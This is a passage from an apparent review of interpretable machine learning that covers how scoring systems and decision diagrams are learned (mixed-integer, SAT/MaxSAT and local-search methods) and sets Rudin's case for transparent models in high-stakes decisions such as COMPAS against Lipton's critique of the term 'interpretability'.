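TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of people rightly flagged and FP the number wrongly flagged. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for one necessary one, so each false alarm counts one ninth. If a score flags 80 of 1,000 people rightly and 200 wrongly, its net benefit at that threshold is 0.08 − 0.2/9 ≈ 0.058. At a threshold of 20%, the same flags would be worth only 0.03.

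Chi and Birbil's method maximises a weighted sum of net benefits over several thresholds, minus a penalty for each feature, and finds a whole-number cut-off on the score for each threshold. For large datasets, where the exact program takes too long, they use simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a worse scoring table to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. On eight public datasets and a large credit dataset, they report high net benefit, with ranking and calibration competitive with those of SLIM, RiskSLIM and standard methods.

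### Scores for quantities, and rules from language models

RegScore, the method of Grzeszczyk and colleagues, predicts a quantity instead of a class and uses fractional points instead of whole numbers. Doctors diagnose pulmonary hypertension from the pressure in the lung arteries, which must be measured with a catheter. RegScore estimates this pressure from yes/no features. With five features, its average error was about 8.5 mmHg. When the researchers used the estimate to classify whether the pressure exceeded 25 mmHg, 86.6% to 86.7% of the classifications were correct, slightly more than with RiskSLIM or FasterRisk. This is a modest gain on data where about 82% of cases are positive, and it may come as much from training on the exact pressures as from using fractional points.

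A second version uses a neural network to read a heart scan and choose five features and their weights separately for each patient. This lowers the average error to 7.2 mmHg, but the reader no longer has one fixed table and can check only the final addition.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues use large language models to prepare features that somebody would otherwise have to prepare. In their system, AgentScore, the models propose rules for a checklist, such as rules based on a ratio of two blood values or a change since the last measurement. Ordinary programs then make the final selection without the models. They check that each rule has a permitted form, test it on patient data, remove duplicates and limit the length of the list. Each remaining rule is worth one point. Across eight prediction tasks from two hospital databases, AgentScore outperformed earlier methods for building scores, and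 its AUC was comparable to that of more flexible interpretable models. On two further tasks, with data from outside the training set, it ranked patients better than the scores in established guidelines.

One of its checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. It gives one point each for lung function of at most 50% of the expected value, lung function of at most 30%, a decline of at least 15% from the best value in five years, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Because the first two rules overlap, the checklist gives very poor lung function double weight while keeping every rule at one point, and anyone at or below 30% is high risk on that basis alone.

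## How decision diagrams are learned within limits on depth and size

Because a decision diagram has no fixed layout, a program that learns one has to choose the questions and decide where each answer leads, and these choices depend on each other. A scoring table always has the same layout, so a program that learns one only has to fill in the numbers.

Standard programs for decision trees, such as CART, avoid most of this search by working greedily from the top. At each node they try every question and keep the one that best separates the classes among the training cases there. A common measure of separation is information gain, the drop in uncertainty about a case's class once the answer is known. Each answer leads to a new node, and the program repeats the step there with the cases that gave that answer.

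In a diagram, an answer can also lead to a node that another branch already uses. Two branches should share a node if the same later questions suit both groups of cases. The program can't determine this until it has chosen those questions, and the best questions depend on which groups reach the node. For example, clients with 9 and 10 points share a node on the fifth level of the credit diagram, and only the last two questions show that they belong together.

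### Growing a tree and merging its branches

Early methods mostly grew a tree and then merged parts of it. Oliver's 1993 method starts with a single leaf and at each step compares every way of splitting a leaf with every way of merging two. It chooses the split or merge that most shortens a coded message describing the diagram and the training classes. As van Dijk reports, the method beat decision trees on simple problems, but later studies found that it merged branches too early on harder ones.

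Kohavi first built decision diagrams from the bottom up in 1994, and a year later he and Li built them from the top down. According to Hu and colleagues, the later method picks a sequence of features, grows a tree that tests the same feature at every node on a level, and merges subtrees that are identical or differ only in branches that no training case reaches.

Florio and colleagues object that methods that build a tree and then merge parts of it choose the questions, and often their order, before the merging starts. The diagram's links are then a by-product of the merging.

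### A mixed-integer program for the whole diagram

Florio and colleagues wrote the first mixed-integer program that chooses the questions and the links together. The user supplies a skeleton, which sets the number of levels and the maximum number of nodes on each. The skeleton 1-2-4-8, for example, allows one node on the first level, two on the second, and so on. A branch can lead to any node on the next level or directly to a class, so easy cases can be classified before the last level. The program may leave nodes unused, so the skeleton is an upper limit on the finished diagram's depth and size.

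For each node u, an unknown dᵤ equals 1 if the diagram uses that node and 0 if it does not. For each possible link from u to v, y⁺ᵤᵥ equals 1 if the "yes" branch of u leads to v, and y⁻ᵤᵥ does the same for the "no" branch. The constraint

dᵤ = Σᵥ y⁺ᵤᵥ = Σᵥ y⁻ᵤᵥ

gives every active node exactly one link for each answer and every inactive node none. Other constraints require every active node below the root to have an incoming link, and stop both branches of a node from leading to the same place.

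The program then sends each training case through the diagram as one unit of flow. The unit enters at the root, whatever flows into a node must flow out again, and flow can use only the links that the program has chosen. To prevent the solver from splitting a case into fractions, each case has one 0-or-1 unknown per level, which fixes whether it takes the "yes" or the "no" side there. One per level is enough because a case visits at most one node on each level. With 500 cases and four levels, the program has 2,000 of these unknowns. An earlier program for trees, by Bertsimas and Dunn, needs one for every combination of case and leaf, or 8,000 for the same cases and a tree with 16 leaves.

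The question at a node v compares a weighted sum of the features, with weights aᵥ, to a threshold bᵥ. A case may take the "yes" side only if aᵥ·x ≥ bᵥ, and the "no" side only if aᵥ·x is below bᵥ by at least 0.0001. The basic version of the program therefore allows questions that combine several features. To limit each question to one feature, the researchers add a binary variable for each feature at each node, require exactly one per node to equal 1, and force the weights of all the other features to zero.

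Many different solutions describe the same diagram. Reversing a question and swapping its two branches leaves every case in the same class. With 15 nodes, this alone gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions of each diagram, and branch and bound wastes time on them because they are all equally good. The program therefore numbers the nodes and requires the "no" branch to lead to a lower number than the "yes" branch. A second rule orders the nodes on each level by their number of incoming links, which removes many copies that differ only in the position of the nodes.

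The objective adds a penalty for size to the share of errors:

minimise (errors / n) + α × (active nodes below the root) / (m − 1)

where n is the number of training cases and m the number of nodes in the skeleton. The penalty works like C₀ in SLIM, except that it applies to nodes instead of features. With 15 nodes, 500 cases and α = 0.1, each extra node costs 0.1/14 ≈ 0.007, so it has to prevent at least four errors. With α = 1 it has to prevent 36.

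Users can also set fixed limits. For instance, capping the sum of the dᵤ at eight limits the diagram to eight question nodes. Another constraint directly limits fragmentation by setting a minimum number of training cases for every active node. Raising this minimum from 5% to 20% of the training cases lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.5% with one-feature questions.

A greedy search first spends 60 seconds building diagrams from the top down. Whenever a level has more branches than the skeleton allows, the search merges the two that lose the least information when combined. The solver starts from the best of these diagrams and has ten minutes to improve on it or prove it optimal.

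### Fifteen nodes in different shapes

Florio and colleagues tried four skeletons, each with 15 question nodes. The widest, 1-2-4-8, has four levels. The next two, 1-2-4-4-4 and 1-2-3-3-3-3, have five and six levels, and the narrowest, 1-2-2-2-2-2-2-2, has eight.

| | 1-2-4-8 | 1-2-2-2-2-2-2-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question nodes | 15 | 15 |
| Most questions for one case | 4 | 8 |
| Most paths from the root to a class | 16 | 256 |
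| Cases at each last-level node, if 500 cases split evenly | about 63 | 250 |

The exclusive-or of eight yes/no features depends on all eight answers. The narrow skeleton is just large enough to express it, but the wide one can't do so with one-feature questions, because each case passes through at most four of them. The wide skeleton can, however, have a different final question for each of eight groups of cases, whereas in the narrow one all the cases still undecided at a given level share two questions.

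The credit diagram has 11 nodes on six levels, with 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 nodes per level. As drawn, it fits only one of these skeletons, 1-2-3-3-3-3. The two wider skeletons have too few levels, and the narrowest has only two nodes on the level where the diagram needs three.

The best shape also varied in practice. The researchers used validation data, separate from the training and test data, to choose a skeleton for each of 108 combinations of dataset and question type. They chose 1-2-4-8 for 33 of them, 1-2-4-4-4 for 27, 1-2-3-3-3-3 for 23 and the narrowest for 25.

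### How often the solver finished, and what it gained

The experiments used 54 public datasets with 47 to 6,435 cases and tested each with both kinds of question, five values of α, five random divisions of the data, and five structures (the four skeletons and an ordinary tree), for a total of 13,500 runs. The solver proved its result optimal within the 600-second limit in 4,356 runs (32%). In 58% of the runs, it either proved its result optimal or improved on the greedy diagram.

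A heavier penalty makes the problem easier because it rules out large diagrams sooner. The solver proved optimality in 42% of the runs with α = 1 but in only 28% with α = 0.01. Validation selected 0.01 most often for diagrams, although it was the hardest setting to solve. The difficulty depended much more on the number of cases than on the number of features.

With one-feature questions, diagrams and trees were about equally accurate on new cases, averaging 79.9% and 79.5%. With questions about several features, the diagrams averaged 80.9% and the trees 79.9%, a statistically significant difference. On 18 datasets where the solver regularly improved on the greedy solution and the best models were not trivial, the gain was 1.9 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours diagrams because they could use whichever of four skeletons did best in validation, while the trees had only one shape,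 with at most four questions per case.

The clear gain in accuracy thus came from the diagrams that are harder to read. A node that tests several features resembles a scoring system, but with decimal weights and no limit on their number. The whole credit score would fit into one such node, reducing the diagram from 11 nodes to 1, but a reader would still have to add up six features. The penalty in the objective is the same for a node with one weight as for one with hundreds. One of the datasets has 484 features, so a 15-node diagram could contain 7,260 weights.

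### SAT and MaxSAT methods for binary decision diagrams

Other researchers describe the diagram using only true/false variables. A SAT solver takes conditions on such variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. MaxSAT divides the conditions into hard ones, which the solution must satisfy, and soft ones, of which it should satisfy as many as possible.

Cabodi, Camurati and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams for Interpretable Machine Learning Classification*, used SAT to find the smallest ordered BDD that makes no training errors, a method they first presented in 2021. Each solver call checks whether a BDD with N nodes can classify every training case correctly. The unknowns encode which feature each node tests, where its branches lead, how the features are ordered and which nodes each case visits. The search starts at N = 3, with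 one node to test a feature and one for each of the two classes, and doubles N until the solver finds a BDD. If 6 nodes are too few and 12 are enough, it then searches from 7 to 12 for the smallest N that works.

This method limits the number of nodes but not the depth, and it works only on very small samples. It found the smallest diagram for all 20 random samples of 26 breast cancer cases. Within three hours, it found the smallest diagram for only 7 of 20 samples of 53 breast cancer cases, and for only 1 of 20 samples of 71 cases from another medical dataset. Requiring no training errors also makes the diagram more likely to fit chance patterns, and the method cannot work if two identical cases have different classes.

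Hu and colleagues limit the depth instead. Their method chooses a sequence of H features and fills in a truth table, which lists a class for each of the 2ᴴ combinations of feature values. For the credit score, the table would have 64 entries. Merging equal parts of the completed table gives the only reduced BDD for that order of features. In the MaxSAT version, the rules for a valid sequence and table are hard constraints, and the correct classification of each training case is a soft constraint, so the solver looks for the table with the fewest training errors.

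The number of symbols needed to write the problem down grows roughly in proportion to

M × H × (2ᴴ + K)

for M cases and K available features. With 500 cases, 50 features and a depth of 6, this is 342,000. Their first version multiplied K by 2ᴴ instead of adding it, which gives 9.6 million. Even the improved version reaches about 25 million at a depth of 12, because every extra level doubles the truth table.

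Some combinations of answers may not occur in the training data, and the solver fills in their entries arbitrarily. Hu and colleagues mark these entries as unknown, then choose values that let more parts of the diagram merge. For example, "?, 1" and "0, ?" can both become "0, 1" and share a node. This makes the diagram smaller without changing its training errors, but it also determines what the model predicts for people whose combination of answers isn't in the data.

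These binary decision diagrams (BDDs) can use at most six different features at depth six, because every path tests the features in the same order. A tree of the same depth can test different features on each branch. On the "anneal" dataset, MaxSAT trees of depth six used 17 features on average and reached 85.8% test accuracy, while the BDDs reached 83.7% with no more than six. On "lymph", a dataset of 148 medical cases, the BDDs reached 84.8% and the trees 80.9%, even though the trees fitted the training data more closely.

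The BDDs were also smaller, but part of the difference in the published node counts comes from including the class nodes. A BDD has two of these, while a tree has one at the end of every path. On the "anneal" data, the BDDs average 14.7 nodes and the trees 39.2. Without the class nodes, the averages are 12.7 and 19.1.

*SAT-Based Learning of Compact Binary Decision Diagrams for Classification* (Shati, Cohen and McIlraith, 2023) lets the solver choose cut-offs for numerical features, which removes the need to turn every possible cut-off into a separate yes/no feature beforehand. The method also handles more than two classes. In a comparison with six questions, it reached higher training accuracy than Hu and colleagues' method on three datasets and tied on the other five.

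The learning problem also includes the size of the finished diagram. For each node, the solver determines whether the node would disappear in the reduced diagram. It can balance size against accuracy from the start, or first maximise accuracy and then use the truth table's empty entries to shrink the diagram. Both approaches made the diagrams much more compact with little loss of accuracy, and the smaller diagrams generalised better.

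Shati and colleagues place a small BDD inside each question so that the model can use more features. An ordinary sequence of eight features needs a truth table with 2⁸ = 256 entries. Four questions that each combine two features need 16 entries for the outer diagram and four for each inner one, 32 in all. This structure rules out many possible diagrams but makes the problem much smaller. These compound questions are also easier to take apart than weighted sums, because one can expand the whole model into an ordinary BDD with one feature per node.

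### Why the smallest diagram is hard to find

Finding a minimum-size BDD for given data is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Fast methods may still exist for data with helpful properties.

One such property is the number of features on which cases from different classes differ. If a defaulter and a non-defaulter have the same records except for PAY_0 and education, a diagram without training errors must test at least one of those two features, or both clients would follow the same path. An algorithm looking for a feature to separate them therefore has only two to try, however many features the dataset contains.

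Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *A General Theoretical Framework for Learning Smallest Interpretable Models*. The running time of their algorithm grows only polynomially with the amount of data if two numbers are fixed: the size of the diagram and the largest number of features on which two cases from opposite classes differ. They also prove a hardness result (W[2]-hardness) that makes it very unlikely that a small diagram size alone would be enough.

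The algorithm starts with an empty model and repeatedly tries every extension that could lead to a smallest one. For trees, it tries at most δ(s + 1) extensions at each step, or 65 if δ is 5 and s is 12. For BDDs, this upper bound grows exponentially with s, because the technique that keeps the number low for trees does not seem to work when branches rejoin. The known theory therefore helps much less with diagrams, though this does not prove that they are harder than trees for every algorithm.

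Komusiewicz, Schidler and colleagues (2025) improved these limits in *Learning Minimum-Size BDDs* with an exact algorithm adapted from one for trees. It is efficient when the diagram is small, each feature has few possible values, and any two cases differ on few features. It can also allow a small number of training errors. They proved lower bounds showing that, in several respects, no algorithm can do much better under standard assumptions, and built a working prototype.

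### Local search on larger datasets

Van Dijk improves a diagram in small steps, without proving that the result is optimal. His program starts with a skeleton and sets its first questions by information gain. It then makes repeated random changes, giving a node a random new question 35% of the time, finding the best cut-off for a randomly chosen feature 60% of the time, and redirecting a link 5% of the time. It keeps a change if the errors plus a penalty for size do not increase. A node drops out when its cut-off becomes infinite, because every case then takes the same branch. The search runs for up to 50,000 steps.

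Local search was much faster than the program of Florio and colleagues. When van Dijk gave that program 20 minutes per dataset, with one-feature questions and no penalty for size, it did not improve on its own greedy diagram for 49 of 57 datasets. It proved optimality for the other eight, none of which had more than 215 cases, though such a proof covers only the training data and the chosen penalty. Local search reached the same training accuracy on seven of those eight and came within 0.1 percentage points on the last. In a separate test on the same eight datasets, local search was more accurate on new cases for five and less accurate for two, probably because van Dijk's tuning could choose from more shapes and penalties.

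He then compared local search with several other methods on all 57 datasets, using one-feature questions. The program IAI optimises trees by local search. Tree in Tree learns diagrams by replacing nodes with small trees and then merging these into the diagram.

| Method | Test accuracy | Question nodes | Depth | Average questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams, local search | 83.7% | 12.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
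| Diagrams, Tree in Tree | 83.6% | 23.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Trees, IAI | 83.3% | 10.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Trees, CART | 83.2% | 26.8 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Trees, van Dijk's own search | 82.9% | 10.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Trees, CART with depth at most 6 | 81.3% | 12.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The diagrams were 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the IAI trees, a difference van Dijk considers negligible, and had about two more nodes and twice the depth. Because the two programs search and tune differently, the comparison with van Dijk's own trees is a better test of letting branches rejoin. The diagrams were 0.8 points more accurate than those trees, again with more nodes and more questions. Sharing did not make the models smaller on these datasets, although van Dijk had expected it to.

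Sharing nodes reduced fragmentation in models of equal size. The average node in a diagram with 40 question nodes received about the same share of the training cases as the average node in a tree with 25.

Van Dijk also created 480 artificial datasets whose true rule was a decision diagram, which should have favoured his method, but it did worse than the trees in most settings. Its training accuracy was also low, even though it could represent the true diagram, so the main obstacle on these datasets was finding a diagram that fitted the data. Running the search 50 times from the same starting diagram and keeping the best result brought its performance close to IAI's.

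### What each limit controls

A limit on depth restricts how many questions are used to classify any one case, but a diagram with six levels and no other limit can still have up to 63 question nodes. A depth limit restricts the number of different features only if the diagram is ordered, as in the method of Hu and colleagues. With the skeleton 1-2-4-8, each case passes through at most four questions, but the whole diagram may use up to 15 features.

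A limit on the number of nodes keeps the diagram small but can still allow long paths. Cabodi and colleagues also have a faster method that does not guarantee the smallest BDD. For a German credit dataset, it produced a BDD with 215 nodes and a longest path of 24 questions. For a thyroid dataset, the BDD had only 150 nodes, but its longest path had 120 questions. A limit on width restricts the number of questions on each level, and so how many groups of cases the model can keep separate there, but it limits the total size only when combined with a limit on depth.

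None of these limits tightly restricts the number of paths through a diagram. In a tree, the number of paths is one more than the number of question nodes, so a tree with 11 question nodes has 12 paths. In a diagram, branches can rejoin, so one node can extend several earlier paths at once. The 11-node credit diagram has 26 paths, 12 of which end in a flag, and the narrow 15-node skeleton allows 256. A client can follow their own path in at most six questions, but someone who wants to list every way of being flagged has to trace all 12 of those paths.

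## The case that small models are transparent by construction

A client who can add up their own points, or follow their own path through a diagram, can see how the model reached its result without anyone explaining it. Many researchers who build such models think courts, hospitals and lenders should choose models on this basis. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop SLIM and RiskSLIM, made the best-known statement of their case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training a black box and then using a second method to produce post-hoc explanations of its outputs. She would rather organisations trained a model that needs no such explanation.

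She usually calls these models "interpretable", meaning that their designers have restricted their form so that people can use or understand them. The right restriction depends on the field. Sparsity suits records with meaningful features, such as age and prior arrests, but it makes little sense for photographs, because a classifier that looked at five pixels would be no easier to understand.

### A model that is its own explanation

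For example, Rudin and Ustun used RiskSLIM to build a risk score that estimates a released prisoner's chance of being arrested again within three years.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | Risk of another arrest |
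|---|---|
| −1 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 95.3% |

These two tables are the entire model, so anyone who has read them has a full and correct account of how it works. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls such models' explanations "faithful and complete by design".

Anyone who knows the relevant facts about a prisoner can therefore recompute the result. A 30-year-old with five prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a predicted risk of 73.1%. The table also shows what each fact contributes, so a prisoner can work out whether an error in his file matters. If he has only four prior arrests, his correct score is 1, and he can show a parole board that the error raised his predicted risk from 50% to 73.1%. If the file listed four arrests and he had three, his score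 would stay the same, and he would know that the error was not worth contesting.

A judge can also see what the table leaves out. It has no line for the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge who thinks this matters knows to weigh it separately. Rudin says COMPAS also ignores the current charge, but she thinks many judges may not know that.

The claims that the tables are complete and that the result can be recomputed are conceptual. They follow from the model's size and publication, and would be equally true of a table with points picked at random. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. In their view, an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and users may well decide not to.

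The claim that each feature's effect is visible needs qualifying. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, a 2025 review, points out that models which add up a separate contribution from each feature can be non-identifiable, meaning that different sets of contributions give the same predictions. Suppose a score gives each patient points for their age band and their blood pressure band. Adding 1 point to every age band and subtracting 1 from every blood pressure band changes nobody's total, but age now appears to add more to everyone's risk. The two credit tables have a similar problem, since they agree on how to classify every client but give different ratios between a payment delay and a degree. A reader can rely on such a table to work out how changing an answer affects the result, but not to judge how important a feature is in general.

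A feature can affect the result at several places in a decision diagram. The credit diagram has two nodes for university education. A "yes" leads straight to a flag at one and to one more question at the other. One client's result is therefore easier to explain than the overall effect of education. Rudin sees an advantage in models of this kind, because a lender could have hundreds of conditions, each sufficient for a refusal, and a refused applicant would need to see only the one they met.

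### One wrong answer on a COMPAS form

Whether people find and correct errors depends on more than the model. A common example is Glenn Rodríguez's miscalculated COMPAS score, which the lawyer Rebecca Wexler reported in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had been in prison in New York State for 26 years, since he was sixteen, for his part in a robbery in which a man died. He had not broken a prison rule for a decade, but in July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

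A staff member had ticked "yes" instead of "no" on question 19, which is about whether the prisoner appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Rodríguez could see the answer but not its weight, because the company that sells COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret. So he compared forms with other prisoners and found one man whose answers differed from his only on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after his "yes" was changed to "no". With a published table of weights, Rodríguez could have worked out the effect of the error from his own form.

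Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude that people must be able to see the scoring as well as their inputs. They write that Rodríguez could not show that the error had affected his score. In a longer account, however, Wexler reports that Rodríguez's comparison did convince a rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to him that the answer "should be changed", but nobody issued a new score. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the old one, and the board granted him parole anyway. In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Wexler argues that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine and contest the score.

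A published formula would have let Rodríguez calculate the correct score himself and show it to the board, but it would not have forced the prison to fix a mistake that its staff had admitted. The answer to Question 19 is also a matter of opinion, and a formula can show how much the score depends on that opinion but not whether the opinion is fair.

A simple score did not prevent a similar mistake in San Francisco in 2017. TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* describes how a judge released a 19-year-old accused of violating his probation, partly on the basis of a risk tool called PSA. Staff had left out an earlier jail term, and without it the tool recommended release. Five days later, police say, he robbed and murdered a 71-year-old man. An open score makes an error easier to find only if someone looks for it, and unlike Rodríguez, a defendant who benefits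 from an error has no reason to look.

### Why the number of features matters

A sparse model has fewer entries for staff to get wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 5% for a form with five entries. But each entry on the short form counts for more, so a single mistake is more likely to change the result, as it did in San Francisco.

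Rudin also appeals to psychology, writing that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. The figure comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. She also cites Nelson Cowan's 2010 article, whose title puts the limit at four. Miller's figure partly describes how many digits or words people can repeat after hearing them once, and he stressed that people can remember more by grouping items into larger units, or chunks. Cowan's lower figure is the number of chunks people can remember when they cannot rehearse or regroup the items.

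Using a printed score takes little memory. Someone adding up the credit score reads one line at a time and has to remember only the running total, so a table of twenty lines would take longer than a table of six but need hardly any more memory. Someone following a diagram has to remember only which node they have reached. Doctors who know a score by heart rely on long-term memory, and the name CHADS2 helps them by combining the items' initials into one word.

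Working memory matters more when someone wants to grasp the whole model at once, for example to predict how several changed answers would combine. Even then, the load depends on how the model is written as well as the number of features. The rule behind the credit score fits in one sentence, but the equivalent diagram has 12 paths to a flag. Miller's and Cowan's findings therefore give a reason to keep models small, but they don't show that five features are acceptable and nine are too many, or that scores and diagrams should have the same limit.

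Rudin and her co-authors do not limit models to seven features either. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues warn that a sparser model is not always more interpretable, and suggest that a lender might combine several small models, such as one for length of credit history and one for past defaults. In their 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues present an 11-feature model as a simple way to predict loan default. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper, a practical standard that does not depend on any particular limit of memory.

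### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin writes that post-hoc "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead of the black box. If they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the people who receive it can't tell whether their case is one of those.

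The doctors' rule of thumb for the sleep apnoea score left out one group of women. Anyone with the score's table can find such a gap, but a black box has no table to check. A simpler account can still be correct, since "any two of the three conditions" is as short as the doctors' rule and describes the score for women exactly. Rudin's argument shows only that an account simpler than every exact description of a model must be wrong somewhere, which is true by definition. Finding out how often it is wrong, and for whom, requires measurement.

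Her argument also applies only to explanations of the whole model. An explanation of one client's result can leave out most of the model and still be exactly right. In the credit score, for example, two large payment delays and a university education are enough for a flag, whatever the other answers are. Researchers can derive such explanations for some black boxes too, so her argument does not rule out every post-hoc explanation.

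An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker partly reconstructed COMPAS from records in Broward County, Florida, and found that the score seems to fall with age along a bent line. Black defendants in these records tend to be younger, so a model that assumes a straight line can wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race. When the researchers subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the score, adding race as a feature barely improved their predictions of what remained.

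They conclude that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history. But they too were approximating a secret formula, and they lacked many of the questionnaire answers it uses. Only publishing the formula could settle the dispute. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently count as interpretable if its owner did so, which makes this case better evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

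An organisation can also exploit the gap between a model and its explanation. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, estimate each feature's contribution by changing the input and recording how the output changes. Many of these altered inputs do not resemble any real person. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that could detect them. It used race to classify real defendants and a harmless feature to classify the altered inputs, so the explanations could show the harmless feature as the important one.

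Later work showed that explanations can be manipulated even without a specially built classifier. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or manipulable, and cite a 2024 study by Brughmans and colleagues on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision. In that study, different methods often gave different explanations for the same case, so an organisation could pick one that did not mention a sensitive feature. With a published scoring table, a reader can check any such explanation against the points.

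One reply is that an approximate explanation can still serve a limited purpose. Rudin herself gives the example of a neural network that read X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. An explanation that is right most of the time is good enough here, because engineers can test whatever it suggests. Rudin would still prefer to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

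US credit law also accepts incomplete explanations. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons but need not describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant. But a lender that uses a credit score may not omit any principal reason or name a factor it did not score.

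Even accurate reasons may not help the applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that US companies typically use methods such as SHAP and LIME to choose the reasons in these letters. In a study of consumer finance, standard methods could highlight features that applicants cannot change, or that would not lead to approval if changed. A scoring table can also penalise people for things they cannot change, such as their age, but they can see this and work out whether any other change would be enough for approval.

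### From the argument to a rule for high-stakes decisions

Rudin proposes that no organisation should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. In 2024, Rudin and colleagues recommended interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions for models that are always right, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ in a scan, and for cases where building an interpretable model is impractical.

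These rules depend on evidence as well as definitions. They matter most if small models can often match the accuracy of black boxes, which Rudin claims mainly for noisy problems such as predicting crime or loan default. They also rely on people understanding small models well enough to use and challenge them, and correcting more errors in practice as a result.

Rudin supports the last point with her own work on New York's power grid. Starting in 2007, she and her team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes, using records of which some were more than a century old. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could discuss the regression models with the team, and their comments helped to find problems in the data and refine the question, which made the predictions more accurate. No second team did the same work with a black box, so nobody can say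 how much of the improvement came from the readable model.

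## The case against preferring small models on grounds of transparency

Some critics of Rudin's proposal doubt that a model can be transparent regardless of who reads it, what they want to know and what its inputs mean. Others think that good test results can justify using a black box, even if nobody can read it.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often call their models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three things they might mean by a transparent model.

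A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that a decision tree could be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one prediction. The credit diagram, for example, has 11 questions, but any one client answers at most six. A reasonable time is subjective, but human capacity is limited, so a linear model with thousands of features fails any sensible standard. A small neural network may pass, since one with two inputs and three hidden units contains only 13 numbers, whereas a 15-node decision diagram can contain thousands if each question combines many features. Simulatability therefore depends on a model's size, not its type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's three meanings, limits the depth of its decision trees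 for this reason.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A question such as "is the diastolic blood pressure over 150?" meets this requirement, but a model with obscure inputs doesn't, even if it is small. Suppose a linear model for hospital patients uses the slope of the heart rate over six hours, divided by its variability and multiplied by the patient's age. A doctor could calculate this number without knowing what it means. A neural network can work directly with the hourly heart rates, which every doctor understands. Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as neural networks, and he cites his own work on clinical time series as an example. But neural networks have this advantage only in their inputs, because their internal weights usually have no plain meaning.

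Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For linear models, researchers can prove that training converges to a unique solution, which gives some confidence that the model will behave well when a program retrains it on new data. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and small models vary. SLIM's solver can prove that its table is optimal. Two runs of van Dijk's local search can produce different diagrams, even though a person can read either one.

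| | Six-line scoring system | Linear model with hundreds of engineered features | Large neural network on raw measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person work through it by hand? | Yes | No | No |
| Do its parts have a plain meaning? | Yes, if the features do | No | The inputs do, but the internal weights don't |
| Do researchers understand its training? | Yes, if a solver proves it optimal | Yes | Only partly |

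Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which definition they are using. Rudin can do this for a six-line score, since it is easy to show that a clerk can recompute the result. Lipton's argument is a stronger objection to the common assumption that being linear or a tree makes a model transparent.

### When a weight has a misleading sign

People often read a linear model's weights as the strength of each feature's association with the outcome. Lipton warns that these weights can change with the choice of features. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

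The following invented figures for 1,000 people show how this happens.

| | Vaccinated people | Of these, had flu | Unvaccinated people | Of these, had flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 240 | 72 (30%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Under 65 | 160 | 8 (5%) | 540 | 81 (15%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 105 (17.5%) |

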